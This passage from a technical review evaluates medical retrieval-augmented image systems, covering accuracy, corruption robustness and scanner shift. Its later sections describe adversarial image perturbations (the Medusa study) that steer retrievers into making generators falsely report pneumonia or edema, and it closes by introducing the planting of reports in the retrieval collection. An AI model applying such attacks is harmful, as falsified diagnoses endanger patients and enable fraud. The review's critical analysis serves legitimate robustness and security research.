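On images with conflicting answers, CLARE raised average accuracy from 45% to 58% with Qwen2-VL and from 46% to 54% with Pixtral. The Qwen2-VL gain depends heavily on one of the five datasets averaged, the breast set, where accuracy rose from 40% to 80% on about five images. Without that set, the gain is six points instead of 13. On images where the answers agreed, accuracy hardly changed.

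A retrieved case can help the generator answer correctly without being useful evidence for a doctor. In one example, the search for a breast ultrasound without cancer first returned a picture of a suspicious lesion, and the generator wrongly answered that there were signs of cancer. After CLARE's training, the search returned a case about shrinking lymph nodes and the answer was correct, but that case hardly explains why this patient has no cancer. In another example, the search first returned a brain scan with no stroke for a patient who had one. After training, it returned a scan that did show a stroke, which supports the answer.

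Mazor and Hope also calculated how well the system would do if it picked the correct answer whenever one of the four cases produced it. Average accuracy on the classification tasks would rise from 67% to 71% with Qwen2-VL and to 73% with Pixtral. For yes/no questions, this calculation overstates the possible gain because two conflicting answers always include the right one, even if the cases are irrelevant. Asking OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, to choose the most informative case did not beat CLARE's weighted average overall, though newer models might choose better.

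### A competition entry that did better without retrieval

In *DS4DH Group at ImageCLEFmedical Caption 2025*, He, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2025) came second in a competition to caption radiology figures from journals, but with a version of their system that used no retrieval. To generate captions, they fine-tuned InstructBLIP, a general vision-language model, on the competition's figures. For retrieval, they used InstructBLIP's image encoder to search 80,091 training images and added the captions of any image with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

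| System | Overall score | Medical concepts (F1) | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.371 | 0.168 | 0.142 |
| Plain retrieval | 0.348 | 0.152 | 0.111 |
| Retrieval within a medical topic, looser threshold | 0.353 | 0.155 | 0.118 |
| Retrieval within a medical topic, stricter threshold | 0.362 | 0.161 | 0.130 |

To reduce irrelevant results, the researchers predicted the medical concepts in each image and searched only among images with related concepts. A stricter threshold for related concepts brought the score closer to the baseline, but this may be because the system used retrieval less often rather than because the retrieved captions became more helpful. When no case passed the threshold, the system wrote its caption without retrieval, as the baseline does.

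The predicted concepts were often wrong, with an F1 of about 0.52, so He and colleagues tried the validation images with the true concepts, which a real system would not have. Even then, two measures of similarity to the true caption were almost the same as without retrieval, a third improved from 0.309 to 0.315, and factual consistency fell from 0.136 to 0.121.

Two of their examples show why a similarity threshold is not enough, as misleading cases scored almost as high as helpful ones. For a brain MRI, the baseline reported no abnormalities, but the system described the abnormality correctly after retrieving two captions that mentioned bright areas in the white matter, with similarities of 0.984 and 0.980. For a chest X-ray with congestion in both lungs and an enlarged heart, it retrieved a case of a widened oesophagus and one of pneumonia in the lower left lung, with similarities of 0.971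 and 0.977, and wrongly reported "left lower lobe pneumonia".

The experiment tested a general image encoder, so it provides little evidence about BiomedCLIP. The generator had also been trained to write captions without references, whereas RULE, MMed-RAG and FactMM-RAG all trained their generators with retrieved text. Some of the loss may have occurred because the generator had not been trained to use the extra captions. In text-only medical question answering, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieval typically added only 1 to 2 points.

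### Refusing to answer on weak evidence

A safer system could refuse to write when the retrieved reports do not fit. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) presents such a system for drafting the Impression of a chest X-ray report. It uses the original CLIP to search 2,696 image-Impression pairs from MIMIC-CXR and writes a draft that cites the retrieved cases, but refuses if the best similarity is below a threshold.

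The system refused a photograph that was not of a chest, but none of the X-rays in its test set. Similarity to the best match averaged 0.98. A general encoder like CLIP probably gives most chest X-rays similar embeddings, so high similarity shows that the image is a chest X-ray but not that the two patients have the same disease.

The lack of refusals is worrying given the retrieval results. Samanta counted a search as successful if at least one of the first five cases shared a finding with the patient. Searches with the image alone succeeded 63.3% of the time. If the refusal test used similar X-rays, more than a third of the drafts would have been based on five cases that shared no finding with the patient.

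Samanta also reports success rates of 95.6% and 97.5%, but those searches combined the X-ray with the patient's own Impression, which is the text the system is supposed to write. The deployed version searches with the image alone, so the relevant success rate is 63.3%.

Citations don't solve the problem either, because a draft can cite a case correctly and still describe the wrong patient's disease. The drafts contained 86.7% of the expected case markers, but no radiologist reviewed them.

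Refusing to answer when the retrieved cases lead to different answers might work better than refusing when similarity is low. Mazor and Hope did not test this, but their results allow an estimate. For skin lesions, Qwen2-VL with ordinary retrieval was right 71% of the time overall and 90% when all four cases led to the same answer. Refusing whenever the answers conflicted would remove most of the errors but leave half of the images unanswered. For retinal disease, the same rule would leave 15% of the images unanswered and raise accuracy only from 62% to 66%. For the eye images with 14 possible findings, it would leave almost all images unanswered and make the remaining answers slightly less accurate. A hospital would have to test such a rule on its own task first.

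### Better retrieval and better answers

Of these studies, MMed-RAG, FactMM-RAG and CLARE measured both the retrieved material and the final answers. The RULE and ImageCLEF experiments scored only the output. Samanta scored retrieval and citations but not whether the drafts were correct.

In the MMed-RAG experiments, Xia and colleagues first tried to train one retriever for all types of image, starting from BiomedCLIP or MedCLIP. The results were unsatisfactory, so they switched to separate retrievers.

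| Retriever | Recall@1 on radiology reports | Answer accuracy on IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.5% |
| MedCLIP | 6.7% | 75.1% |
| BiomedCLIP | 15.7% | 79.1% |
| MMed-RAG's radiology retriever | 45.6% | 84.8% |

Better retrieval was associated with better answers, but with diminishing returns. The radiology retriever found the right report almost three times as often as BiomedCLIP but improved accuracy by less than six points. The two columns are also not fully comparable, because the accuracy test used fine-tuned versions of MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP, while the recall test appears to have used the original versions.

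The FactMM-RAG study gives a clearer comparison because it scored retrieved and generated reports the same way. The table shows the CheXbert F1 for each retriever's best match and for the report LLaVA wrote from it.

| Retriever | Retrieved, MIMIC-CXR | Generated, MIMIC-CXR | Retrieved, CheXpert | Generated, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.496 | – | 0.371 |
| CLIP | 0.341 | 0.507 | 0.285 | 0.381 |
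| BiomedCLIP | – | 0.502 | 0.386 | 0.380 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.444 | 0.406 |
| MedCLIP | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.478 | 0.408 |
| FactMM-RAG | 0.605 | 0.602 | 0.491 | 0.475 |

The table omits one score for BiomedCLIP because the published row repeats its results for generated reports on all four measures, probably because of a copying error. BiomedCLIP improved the generated reports by less than one point on either dataset, about as much as the general CLIP did.

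LLaVA's reports were better than the retrieved ones when retrieval was poor, but not when it was good. CLIP retrieved poor reports, yet LLaVA wrote much better ones, presumably by relying on the X-ray. With MedCLIP on CheXpert, copying the retrieved report unchanged would have scored 0.478, while LLaVA's new report scored 0.408. Even with FactMM-RAG's own retriever, the generated reports were no better than the retrieved ones on this measure.

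A much better retriever could still make a large difference. When Sun and colleagues used the true report to pick the most similar one in the collection, the generated reports scored 0.972 on MIMIC-CXR. A real retriever would not have the true report, but the result shows that the collection contains suitable reports and that LLaVA can use them.

For CLARE, Mazor and Hope had GPT-5.2 judge which of two retrieved cases was more relevant to the correct answer. With Qwen2-VL, GPT-5.2 preferred the case from the trained retriever in 41% of comparisons and the one from the earlier retriever in 26%; the rest were ties. Mazor and Hope also replaced their general-purpose retriever, Jina CLIP, with BiomedCLIP. The table gives average accuracy over five classification datasets and the yes/no questions from three question sets.

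| Retriever | Qwen2-VL, before CLARE | Qwen2-VL, after CLARE | Pixtral, before CLARE | Pixtral, after CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jina CLIP | 72.0% | 74.5% | 71.3% | 74.1% |
| BiomedCLIP | 72.6% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 73.9% |

Without retrieval, the averages were 67.1% for Qwen2-VL and 68.3% for Pixtral. Retrieval therefore helped, but BiomedCLIP's medical training gave it no clear advantage over a general encoder, even though much of the collection came from the journal archive it was trained on. The generators had learned to handle imperfect cases, which may have hidden differences between the retrievers. In a separate test on VQA-RAD's yes/no questions, random cases lowered the trained Pixtral system's accuracy only to 70%, compared with 72% for Pixtral without retrieval.

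## Tests with damaged images

The experiments with complete systems mostly used clean images from public datasets. In a hospital, images can be damaged when patients move during a scan, exposure settings vary or software compresses files. Such accidental damage is called corruption, to distinguish it from an attacker's deliberate changes.

### MediMeta-C and mean corruption error

*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduces MediMeta-C, a benchmark for measuring the effect of image corruption. Its five datasets cover blood cells, mammograms, chest X-rays, fundus photographs (of the back of the eye) and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina). Each dataset is corrupted in seven ways: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness changes, contrast changes and pixelation. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which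 gives 175 sets of damaged images. The paper also uses MedMNIST-C, an earlier benchmark with smaller images.

The task was zero-shot classification, not retrieval. The main measure was mean corruption error (mCE), which compares an encoder's errors with those of OpenAI's CLIP. For a corruption c,

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{CLIP}}_{s,c}}\qquad\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c$$

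where $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images the encoder labels wrongly at severity s. As a percentage, CLIP's own score is always 100, and lower is better.

Here is a made-up example with one corruption and only two severities:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Mild noise | Severe noise | Sum of errors | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 55% | 45% | 45 + 55 = 100 | 100 |
| A | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20 + 50 = 70 | 70 |
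| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60 + 60 = 120 | 120 |

If encoder A had a CE of 90 for blur, its mCE over the two corruptions would be 80. Severe noise lowers A's accuracy by 40 points and doesn't lower B's, yet A gets the better score. The mCE therefore compares an encoder's performance on damaged images with CLIP's, but doesn't measure how much the damage lowered the encoder's accuracy. Measuring that drop requires the accuracies before and after the damage.

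### BiomedCLIP before and after corruption

The table gives BiomedCLIP's accuracy on clean images and its average accuracy over all corruptions and severities. The "guessing" column gives the accuracy expected from choosing a class at random.

| Images | Guessing | Clean | Corrupted | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediMeta-C: blood cells | 12.5% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 112 |
| MediMeta-C: mammograms | 50% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 89 |
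| MediMeta-C: chest X-rays | 33% | 37.5% | 38.0% | 98 |
| MediMeta-C: fundus | 50% | 20.9% | 21.0% | 372 |
| MediMeta-C: OCT | 25% | 20.7% | 22.1% | 104 |
| MedMNIST-C: blood cells | 12.5% | 22.7% | 21.2% | 90 |
| MedMNIST-C: breast tumours | 50% | 73.1% | 71.7% | 68 |
| MedMNIST-C: chest X-rays | 50% | 52.6% | 41.2% | 115 |
| MedMNIST-C: fundus | 20% | 18.0% | 21.5% | 122 |
| MedMNIST-C: OCT | 25% | 25.5% | 27.4% | 98 |

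BiomedCLIP's accuracies do not support Imam and colleagues' conclusion that existing medical encoders do well on clean images and degrade severely under corruption. Corruption lowered its accuracy by more than two points on only one of the ten datasets, and its accuracy rose on six. This does not show that BiomedCLIP is robust, because it was close to guessing, or below it, on most of the clean images and so had little accuracy to lose.

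On the MediMeta fundus photographs, BiomedCLIP scored 20.94% on clean images and exactly the same under five of the seven corruptions. The only classes are normal and abnormal, so it probably gave nearly every photograph the rarer label. Its error on clean images was already 364% of CLIP's, so almost none of its mean corruption error (mCE) of 372 came from the damage.

The MedMNIST set of chest X-rays is the exception. BiomedCLIP's accuracy on it fell from 52.6% to between 37% and 40% under noise, blur and pixelation, but rose slightly under brightness changes. An encoder that gave every X-ray the less common label would score 37.5%, so the damage probably pushed BiomedCLIP towards a single label. A retriever with the equivalent failure would return the same few reports for many different patients, which a classification benchmark cannot detect.

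### RobustMedCLIP, a proposed repair

Imam and colleagues also fine-tuned BiomedCLIP into a model they call RobustMedCLIP. They trained it only on clean images, expecting that variety in the types of image would make it more robust. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+AB$$

In BiomedCLIP's image encoder, W has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000. Imam and colleagues chose a rank of 16, so A and B have 768 × 16 entries each, about 25,000 together. They adapted three matrices in each of the encoder's 12 layers, so training changed about 885,000 numbers, 1% of the total. The loss was lower when the model placed each image near the name of its class.

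The main version used 10% of each training set, or about 1,200 labelled blood cell images and 9,200 OCT scans, so it needs more than a handful of examples. The results on MediMeta-C were as follows.

| Images | BiomedCLIP, corrupted | RobustMedCLIP, clean | RobustMedCLIP, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 8.3% | 80.1% | 42.7% |
| Mammograms | 48.6% | 60.7% | 60.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 38.0% | 60.9% | 50.8% |
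| Fundus | 21.0% | 79.4% | 71.6% |
| OCT | 22.1% | 67.7% | 48.2% |

The gains on mammograms and fundus photographs are less impressive than they look. Always choosing the more common label would probably score 60.4% on the mammograms and 79.1% on the fundus photographs, because other encoders got these same scores under different corruptions. RobustMedCLIP's scores on clean images are only one or two images better than that. The gains on blood cells and OCT scans are real. On MedMNIST-C, fine-tuning helped with three datasets but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 71.7% to 65.7% for breast tumours and from 21.5% to 14.1% for fundus photographs.

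RobustMedCLIP is more accurate than BiomedCLIP on most damaged images, but it loses far more accuracy when the images are damaged. On blood cells, its accuracy fell from 80% to 68% under brightness changes, to 24% under pixelation and to 19% under impulse noise. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning the classification tasks. The experiment would have needed another model, trained on the same labelled images by an ordinary method, to separate this effect from resistance to damage.

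The effect of adding training data points the same way. These are the results for blood cells:

| Share of training images | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46.4% | 31.2% | 0.43 hours |
| 3% | 66.5% | 32.2% | 0.68 hours |
| 7% | 73.3% | 44.8% | 1.28 hours |
| 10% | 80.1% | 42.7% | 1.62 hours |

Going from 1% to 3% added 20 points of accuracy on clean images but only one point on damaged ones. Going from 7% to 10% improved accuracy on clean images but slightly lowered it on damaged ones. Training takes little computation, and a hospital's main expense would be the labels. A version that started from MedCLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder learned almost nothing, reaching 16.7% accuracy on clean blood cell images.

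Imam and colleagues did not test RobustMedCLIP as a retriever. Its training pulls all images of one class towards the same class name, which could remove details that distinguish one patient's report from another's. Training does not change the text encoder, so a hospital could keep its stored report embeddings.

### Hiding part of a chest X-ray

Deanda and colleagues tested retrieval directly by covering part of each of 1,770 chest X-rays with a randomly placed block and searching the 994 MIMIC-CXR reports described earlier. They tested CLIP, CXR-CLIP, MedCLIP and CXR-RePaiR (a version of CLIP fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR), but not BiomedCLIP, PMC-CLIP or MONET. The table gives Recall@5, for which chance is 0.50%.

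| Share of image hidden | CLIP | MedCLIP | CXR-RePaiR | CXR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57% | 1.19% | 14.76% | 48.56% |
| 1% | 0.51% | 1.30% | 13.69% | 46.92% |
| 4% | 0.40% | 1.19% | 13.35% | 43.47% |
| 9% | 0.51% | 1.02% | 10.24% | 37.42% |
| 25% | 0.40% | 0.73% | 5.43% | 20.41% |
| 49% | 0.62% | 0.62% | 1.36% | 5.94% |
| 81% | 0.45% | 0.40% | 0.45% | 0.34% |

CXR-CLIP lost 23% of its Recall@5 when 9% of the image was hidden, and 58% when 25% was hidden. Its recall fell faster than the hidden area grew, though Deanda and colleagues describe the decline as roughly proportional to that area.

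The position of the block may explain part of this. If the block is square and lies entirely inside the image, at 25% coverage it is half as wide and half as high as the X-ray. It therefore always covers the centre, where the heart and large vessels usually are. Because the edges of an X-ray show mostly shoulders, arms and background, the block can hide much more than a quarter of the useful information.

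The procedure may also exaggerate the decline. In the published algorithm, the program hides a new random block of the X-ray each time it compares the image with a report. One report might be scored against a copy with the left lung hidden, and the next against a copy with the right lung hidden. In a real search, every report would be compared with the same damaged image. If the code follows the published algorithm, some of the errors come from this extra randomness.

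### Is MedCLIP more robust?

Deanda and colleagues suggest that MedCLIP may be more robust than the others because its recall declined more slowly. With a quarter of the image hidden, it kept 61% of its Recall@5, compared with 42% for CXR-CLIP. But an encoder that ignored the image completely would keep 100%, because its recall would be 0.50% throughout. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level r from both scores:

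$$\text{share kept}=\frac{R_{\text{hidden}}-r}{R_{\text{clean}}-r}$$

This is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1.19 − 0.50), or 33%, for MedCLIP and (20.41 − 0.50)/(48.56 − 0.50), or 41%, for CXR-CLIP. The same correction gives mixed results at other values of K.

| Encoder | Recall@5 kept | Recall@10 kept | Recall@100 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-CLIP | 41% | 47% | 73% |
| CXR-RePaiR | 35% | 34% | 52% |
| MedCLIP | 33% | 51% | 66% |

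MedCLIP has no consistent advantage, and its Recall@5 figures are based on very few correct retrievals. It found the right report for 21 of the 1,770 clean X-rays and for 13 when a quarter of each image was hidden, while guessing would find about nine. Deanda and colleagues also suggest that hiding a small part of the image may help MedCLIP by reducing noise, but the increase supporting this, from 1.19% to 1.30%, amounts to two X-rays.

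### Faults and unavoidable losses

If a block covers a small pneumothorax, neither a retriever nor a radiologist can be expected to match the image to the report that describes it, so lower recall is the correct result. If the image is only darker and a radiologist could still read it, lower recall is a fault in the encoder. Noise, blur and pixelation may or may not hide an abnormality, depending on how severe they are and how large the abnormality is.

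Neither experiment separates the two, because no radiologist read the damaged images. To separate the two, researchers could take X-rays on which experts have marked the abnormality, then cover the abnormality in one copy and an equal area of healthy tissue in another. A large drop for the second copy would suggest that the encoder reacts to the block itself.

Recall@K counts every miss alike, so it also cannot show whether an encoder responds sensibly when an image is missing information. A good retriever would give all reports a lower similarity, instead of strongly matching the image to reports of normal lungs, so that the system could ask for a new image.

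Brightness changes and rotation are better tests for faults because they usually leave the anatomy visible. RobustMedCLIP's accuracy on OCT scans fell from 67.7% to 49.9% under brightness changes, which is probably a fault except where the change was strong enough to erase detail. In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026), turning an image of a liver abscess upside down lowered BiomedCLIP's similarity score between the image and its description from 0.459 to 0.306. The rotation removed no information, but this is a single image, and the drop would affect a search only if the image's similarity to other descriptions fell less.

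For report retrieval, Elallaf and colleagues tested MedProbCLIP and its three comparison models on MIMIC-CXR images altered with blur, noise, brightness and contrast changes, and rotation. Noise did the most harm, and even mild noise substantially reduced the performance of all four models. Brightness and contrast changes reduced recall steadily, with sharp drops at the extremes. Some models did better at certain levels of blur than the overall trend suggests, which Elallaf and colleagues attribute to unstable rankings rather than robustness. All four models started far above chance, so the chance level distorts the comparison much less than it does for MedCLIP.

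In retrieval-augmented generation, the generator usually receives the same damaged image as the retriever, so both may fail on the same cases. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) reports how image corruption affected five models that answer questions about medical images. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost up to 36.1 points. LLaVA-Med, the generator in RULE, was among the models that lost less than eight points. A small loss may only mean that a model relies little on the image.

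### Differences between scanners and hospitals

Artificial noise is easy to control, but hospitals are more likely to encounter a new scanner, a different protocol or a different group of patients. Several 2026 studies tested BiomedCLIP on these changes, but as a classifier, not as a retriever of reports. None included PMC-CLIP or MONET.

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, compared dermoscopic images with ordinary clinical photographs of skin. They measured the distance from each photograph's embedding to the ten nearest dermoscopic images. The typical distance was 5.5 times as large as for new dermoscopic images with BiomedCLIP, and 2.4 times as large with CLIP. Akhtar and Tanveer attribute BiomedCLIP's higher ratio to how tightly it packs the dermoscopic images together.

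This sensitivity could help a retriever block searches when its collection contains the wrong kind of image. A filter designed to reject about 5% of familiar images rejected 83% of the photographs with BiomedCLIP but only 1% with CLIP, although it used a different score for each encoder. If the photographs show the same diseases as the collection, however, the filter would also block searches for many patients whom the system could have helped.

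Akhtar and Tanveer also found that a method can do well on average but fail on one disease. They used BiomedCLIP with a method that returns a set of possible diagnoses and aims to include the right one 95% of the time. On dermoscopic images from other sources, the sets included the right diagnosis in 96.4% of cases overall but only 77.0% of cases of actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition, even though they contained an average of six of the seven possible labels.

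Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on mammograms in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*. They trained simple classifiers on frozen embeddings from 15 image encoders. For each task, they used one dataset for training and others for testing, with data from 12 countries and regions in all. The table shows the average AUROC on the datasets not used for training. BI-RADS is the scale radiologists use to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks.

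| Encoder | BI-RADS | Breast density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.609 | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| DINOv3 (general images, no text) | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| Best mammography encoder for each task | 0.688 | 0.865 | 0.718 |

BiomedCLIP did slightly worse than DINOv3, which had no medical training. Across the 15 encoders, AUROC for BI-RADS and breast density was on average 0.092 lower on outside datasets than on the training source. Scanners alone may not explain this drop, because the datasets also differ in patients, labels and technique, and one consists of scanned film.

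Pathology researchers can isolate the scanner's effect by scanning the same tissue on several machines. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes searches that must match such scans to each other. Any failure to match them is clearly an error, because the tissue is identical. The results suggest that each scanner shifts all the embeddings in roughly the same direction. Subtracting each scanner's average embedding might correct this shift, but it would also remove real medical differences if one scanner served sicker patients.

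*Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) shows how difficult these effects are to detect. The researchers predicted the stage of liver scarring from 460 MRI examinations on three scanners. On one scanner, a model's AUROC for cirrhosis was 0.726 when the training data included that scanner and 0.171 when they did not. This gap led them to a processing error that had left the liver image empty in 115 examinations. They could identify the scanner from every type of embedding they tested, but the strength of this signal did not predict how well a model worked on a new scanner. A hospital therefore has to test a retriever's searches on a scanner left out of training, because checking whether the embeddings identify the scanner doesn't show how well the retriever will work.

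Training can also discourage an encoder from relying on the scanner. In contrastive training, an encoder can rule out some reports simply because they belong to images from a different machine. Luo, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-CLIP*, make this shortcut less useful by giving more weight to mismatched reports whose images had similar scanner settings. For image i and another patient's report j, the weight in the loss is multiplied by

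$$\exp\left(\frac{\mu\,\alpha\,K_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of the scanner settings, from 0 to 1, and μ and α control the strength of the correction. With the chest X-ray values (μ = 0.5, α = 0.5, τ = 0.1), a mismatched report from an identical set-up counts about 12 times as much as usual. The encoder then has to find a difference in the images' content. It needs the scanner settings only during training.

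Meta-CLIP raised average AUROC from 73.1 to 74.5 on chest CT scans from its training source and also improved results on an outside CT dataset. These tests measured how well it recognised diseases, not whether a patient scanned on two machines would get the same reports.

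## Tests with deliberately altered images and planted reports

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to cause a model to make a mistake. Noise and blur damage an image at random, but an attacker chooses the perturbation to do the most harm. It can mislead an encoder even if a radiologist sees no difference. An attacker who can add reports to a retrieval system's collection can also mislead the system without changing the patient's image.

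### Attacks on the encoder alone

An attacker with full access to an encoder can defeat it with tiny changes to an image. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on 16 datasets fell from 61.5% to 2.7%, and BiomedCLIP's accuracy also fell to almost zero. Their defence, which adds a correcting change to each incoming image, restored CLIP's accuracy to 51.7% but BiomedCLIP's only to about 34%.

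*How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) reports a much milder effect on tissue images. Changes of up to 1% of the brightness range had little effect, and changes of up to 30% lowered accuracy by at most about 20 points. BiomedCLIP was among the more robust encoders. The weaker attack probably explains the difference. This test computed each change in a single step, while Liu and colleagues refined theirs repeatedly, so the encoders that did well here may still fail against a stronger attack.

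Both tests measured classification. Neither shows whether an attacker who cannot inspect a hospital's retriever could make it return the wrong reports.

### The Medusa experiment

*Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on complete systems. The researchers altered normal chest X-rays so that the retriever would return reports of pneumonia or edema (here, fluid in the lungs) and the generator would then report that disease.

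The attacker in this scenario can submit an altered X-ray but cannot change the report collection or see inside the retriever. Shang and colleagues therefore computed the alterations using other image-text encoders and tested whether they also worked on the target retriever. They suggest that an attacker might do this to support a false insurance claim or fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis.

The test used 100 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR that the system had consistently classified as normal. For each disease, the collection held 1,000 reports of the disease and 1,000 normal reports. The retrievers, labelled PMC-CLIP, MONET and BiomedCLIP, passed five reports to one of two generators, the general LLaVA or the medical LLaVA-Med.

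An AI judge, DeepSeek, checked whether each generated report described the target disease. The attack success rate is the share of altered X-rays whose reports DeepSeek marked as describing that disease. On 500 other generated reports, DeepSeek agreed with the majority of three medical annotators 96.6% of the time. It wrongly found disease in only about six of the 250 normal reports, so its errors cannot explain high success rates.

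The table shows success rates when each pixel could change by at most 2 or 32 of 255 brightness levels.

| Task and generator | PMC-CLIP, 2 | PMC-CLIP, 32 | MONET, 2 | MONET, 32 | BiomedCLIP, 2 | BiomedCLIP, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, LLaVA-Med | 98% | 99% | 14% | 87% | 48% | 93% |
| Pneumonia, LLaVA | 90% | 88% | 19% | 72% | 40% | 87% |
| Edema, LLaVA-Med | 83% | 94% | 11% | 73% | 39% | 82% |
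| Edema, LLaVA | 84% | 91% | 17% | 72% | 32% | 87% |

Shang and colleagues claim an average success rate of over 90% "under appropriate parameter configuration". This holds for pneumonia with LLaVA-Med at the largest change, where the three retrievers average 93%. But at that size of change, all six pneumonia results average 88% and the six edema results average 83%. At the smallest change, the averages are 52% for pneumonia and 44% for edema.

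The largest change is an eighth of the full brightness range, which a radiologist might notice as grain. When changes were limited to eight brightness levels, the pneumonia attack with LLaVA-Med succeeded 63% of the time on MONET and 66% on BiomedCLIP. With 100 images, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between these figures could be due to chance.

All the attacks added a disease to a normal X-ray. An attack that hid a real disease could be more dangerous, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would work as well.

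### Accuracy without an attack

Shang and colleagues also measured how much retrieval helped when nobody had altered the images.

| Retriever | Pneumonia, LLaVA-Med | Pneumonia, LLaVA | Edema, LLaVA-Med | Edema, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 65.8% | 77.6% | 68.1% |
| PMC-CLIP | 78.4% | 69.7% | 83.5% | 77.9% |
| MONET | 85.4% | 77.2% | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| BiomedCLIP | 81.9% | 74.5% | 84.2% | 76.3% |

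Retrieval improved accuracy in every case, by 4 to 17 points. The task is easier than finding a patient's own report, because the retriever only has to favour either reports of disease or normal reports in a collection split evenly between them.

### The missing control

The results for PMC-CLIP hardly depend on the attack's method or strength. With LLaVA-Med, Medusa's success rate for pneumonia was 95% to 99% at all five strengths tested, and two older methods' rates were 93% to 99%. Shang and colleagues conclude that PMC-CLIP is highly sensitive to attack, but the system might have reported pneumonia for many of these X-rays without any attack.

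Running the same 100 X-rays unaltered and having the judge score the reports would show the rate of false alarms, but Shang and colleagues do not report this rate. They print the judge's verdict for only two unaltered X-rays, both negative. They had screened the X-rays, which should have removed most false alarms, but they do not say which retriever and generator they used for the screening.

LLaVA-Med's F1 scores for pneumonia were 0.807 with PMC-CLIP, 0.869 with MONET and 0.801 with BiomedCLIP. If half of the test images were normal, these scores and the accuracies above imply false alarms on roughly 34% of normal X-rays with PMC-CLIP, 26% with MONET and 9% with BiomedCLIP. False alarms alone are therefore unlikely to explain a 98% success rate on PMC-CLIP.

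However, the attack may not have steered the search towards pneumonia. Half of the reports in the collection described the disease, so five reports chosen at random would include at least one pneumonia report 97% of the time. If one such report is enough to make the generator report pneumonia, any change that scrambled the search would almost always appear to succeed. Adding random noise of the same strength to the images instead would test this explanation. Scrambling would also appear to succeed less often in a collection where only 5% of reports described pneumonia, because five random reports would include at least one of those 23% of the time.

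The evidence is stronger for MONET and BiomedCLIP, where success and the number of pneumonia reports retrieved both rose steeply with the size of the change. The older methods never exceeded 10% on MONET in the pneumonia test. On BiomedCLIP, they scored between 20% and 39% with no clear trend, so some of Medusa's 40% to 48% at the smallest change may not be due to its steering of the search.

The altered X-ray may also mislead the generator directly. Shang and colleagues write that the generator received the "original image" along with the reports, which could mean the altered X-ray that the user submitted. They would need to repeat the attack without retrieval to measure any direct effect.

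A successful attack does not always produce a convincing report. In one printed example, the generator described pneumonia in both lungs but also wrote that the lungs "appear clear". In another, it described a pacemaker and an old fracture near the shoulder as unchanged, which it may have copied from another patient's report. A careful doctor might notice such errors, but the judge only checked the report for the disease.

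### Doubts about which retrievers Medusa attacked

The retrievers that Shang and colleagues describe do not match the published models of the same names.

| Name | Image encoder listed | Image encoder published | Training data listed | Training data published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | PMC-OA | PMC-OA |
| MONET | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 | MIMIC-CXR | Skin images |
| BiomedCLIP | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/16 | Medifics | PMC-15M |

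Further training could explain the different data for MONET and BiomedCLIP, since the paper calls it "fine-tuning" data, but it could not turn a ViT-L/14 into a ResNet-50. The list contains the right three image encoders under the wrong names, so Shang and colleagues may have mislabelled them. However, the text encoders for MONET and BiomedCLIP do not match either. The results may therefore not apply to the versions a hospital could download.

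The clearest reason for doubt is that MONET gave the highest accuracy on unaltered chest X-rays, although the published MONET is a dermatology encoder. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR should do well here, because the collection included MIMIC-CXR reports.

The listed architectures would also help explain why PMC-CLIP was so easy to attack, because attacks often transfer better between similar encoders. Shang and colleagues computed the image changes on four encoders. Three of these use ViT-B/16, the image encoder they list for PMC-CLIP, and none uses ResNet-50, which they list for MONET, the hardest target. The published BiomedCLIP also uses ViT-B/16, so it could be easier to attack than the version in this experiment.

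### Planted reports

To plant reports, an attacker must be able to add entries to the collection, for example through a contributor's account or an automatic update, but does not have to alter any patient's X-ray.

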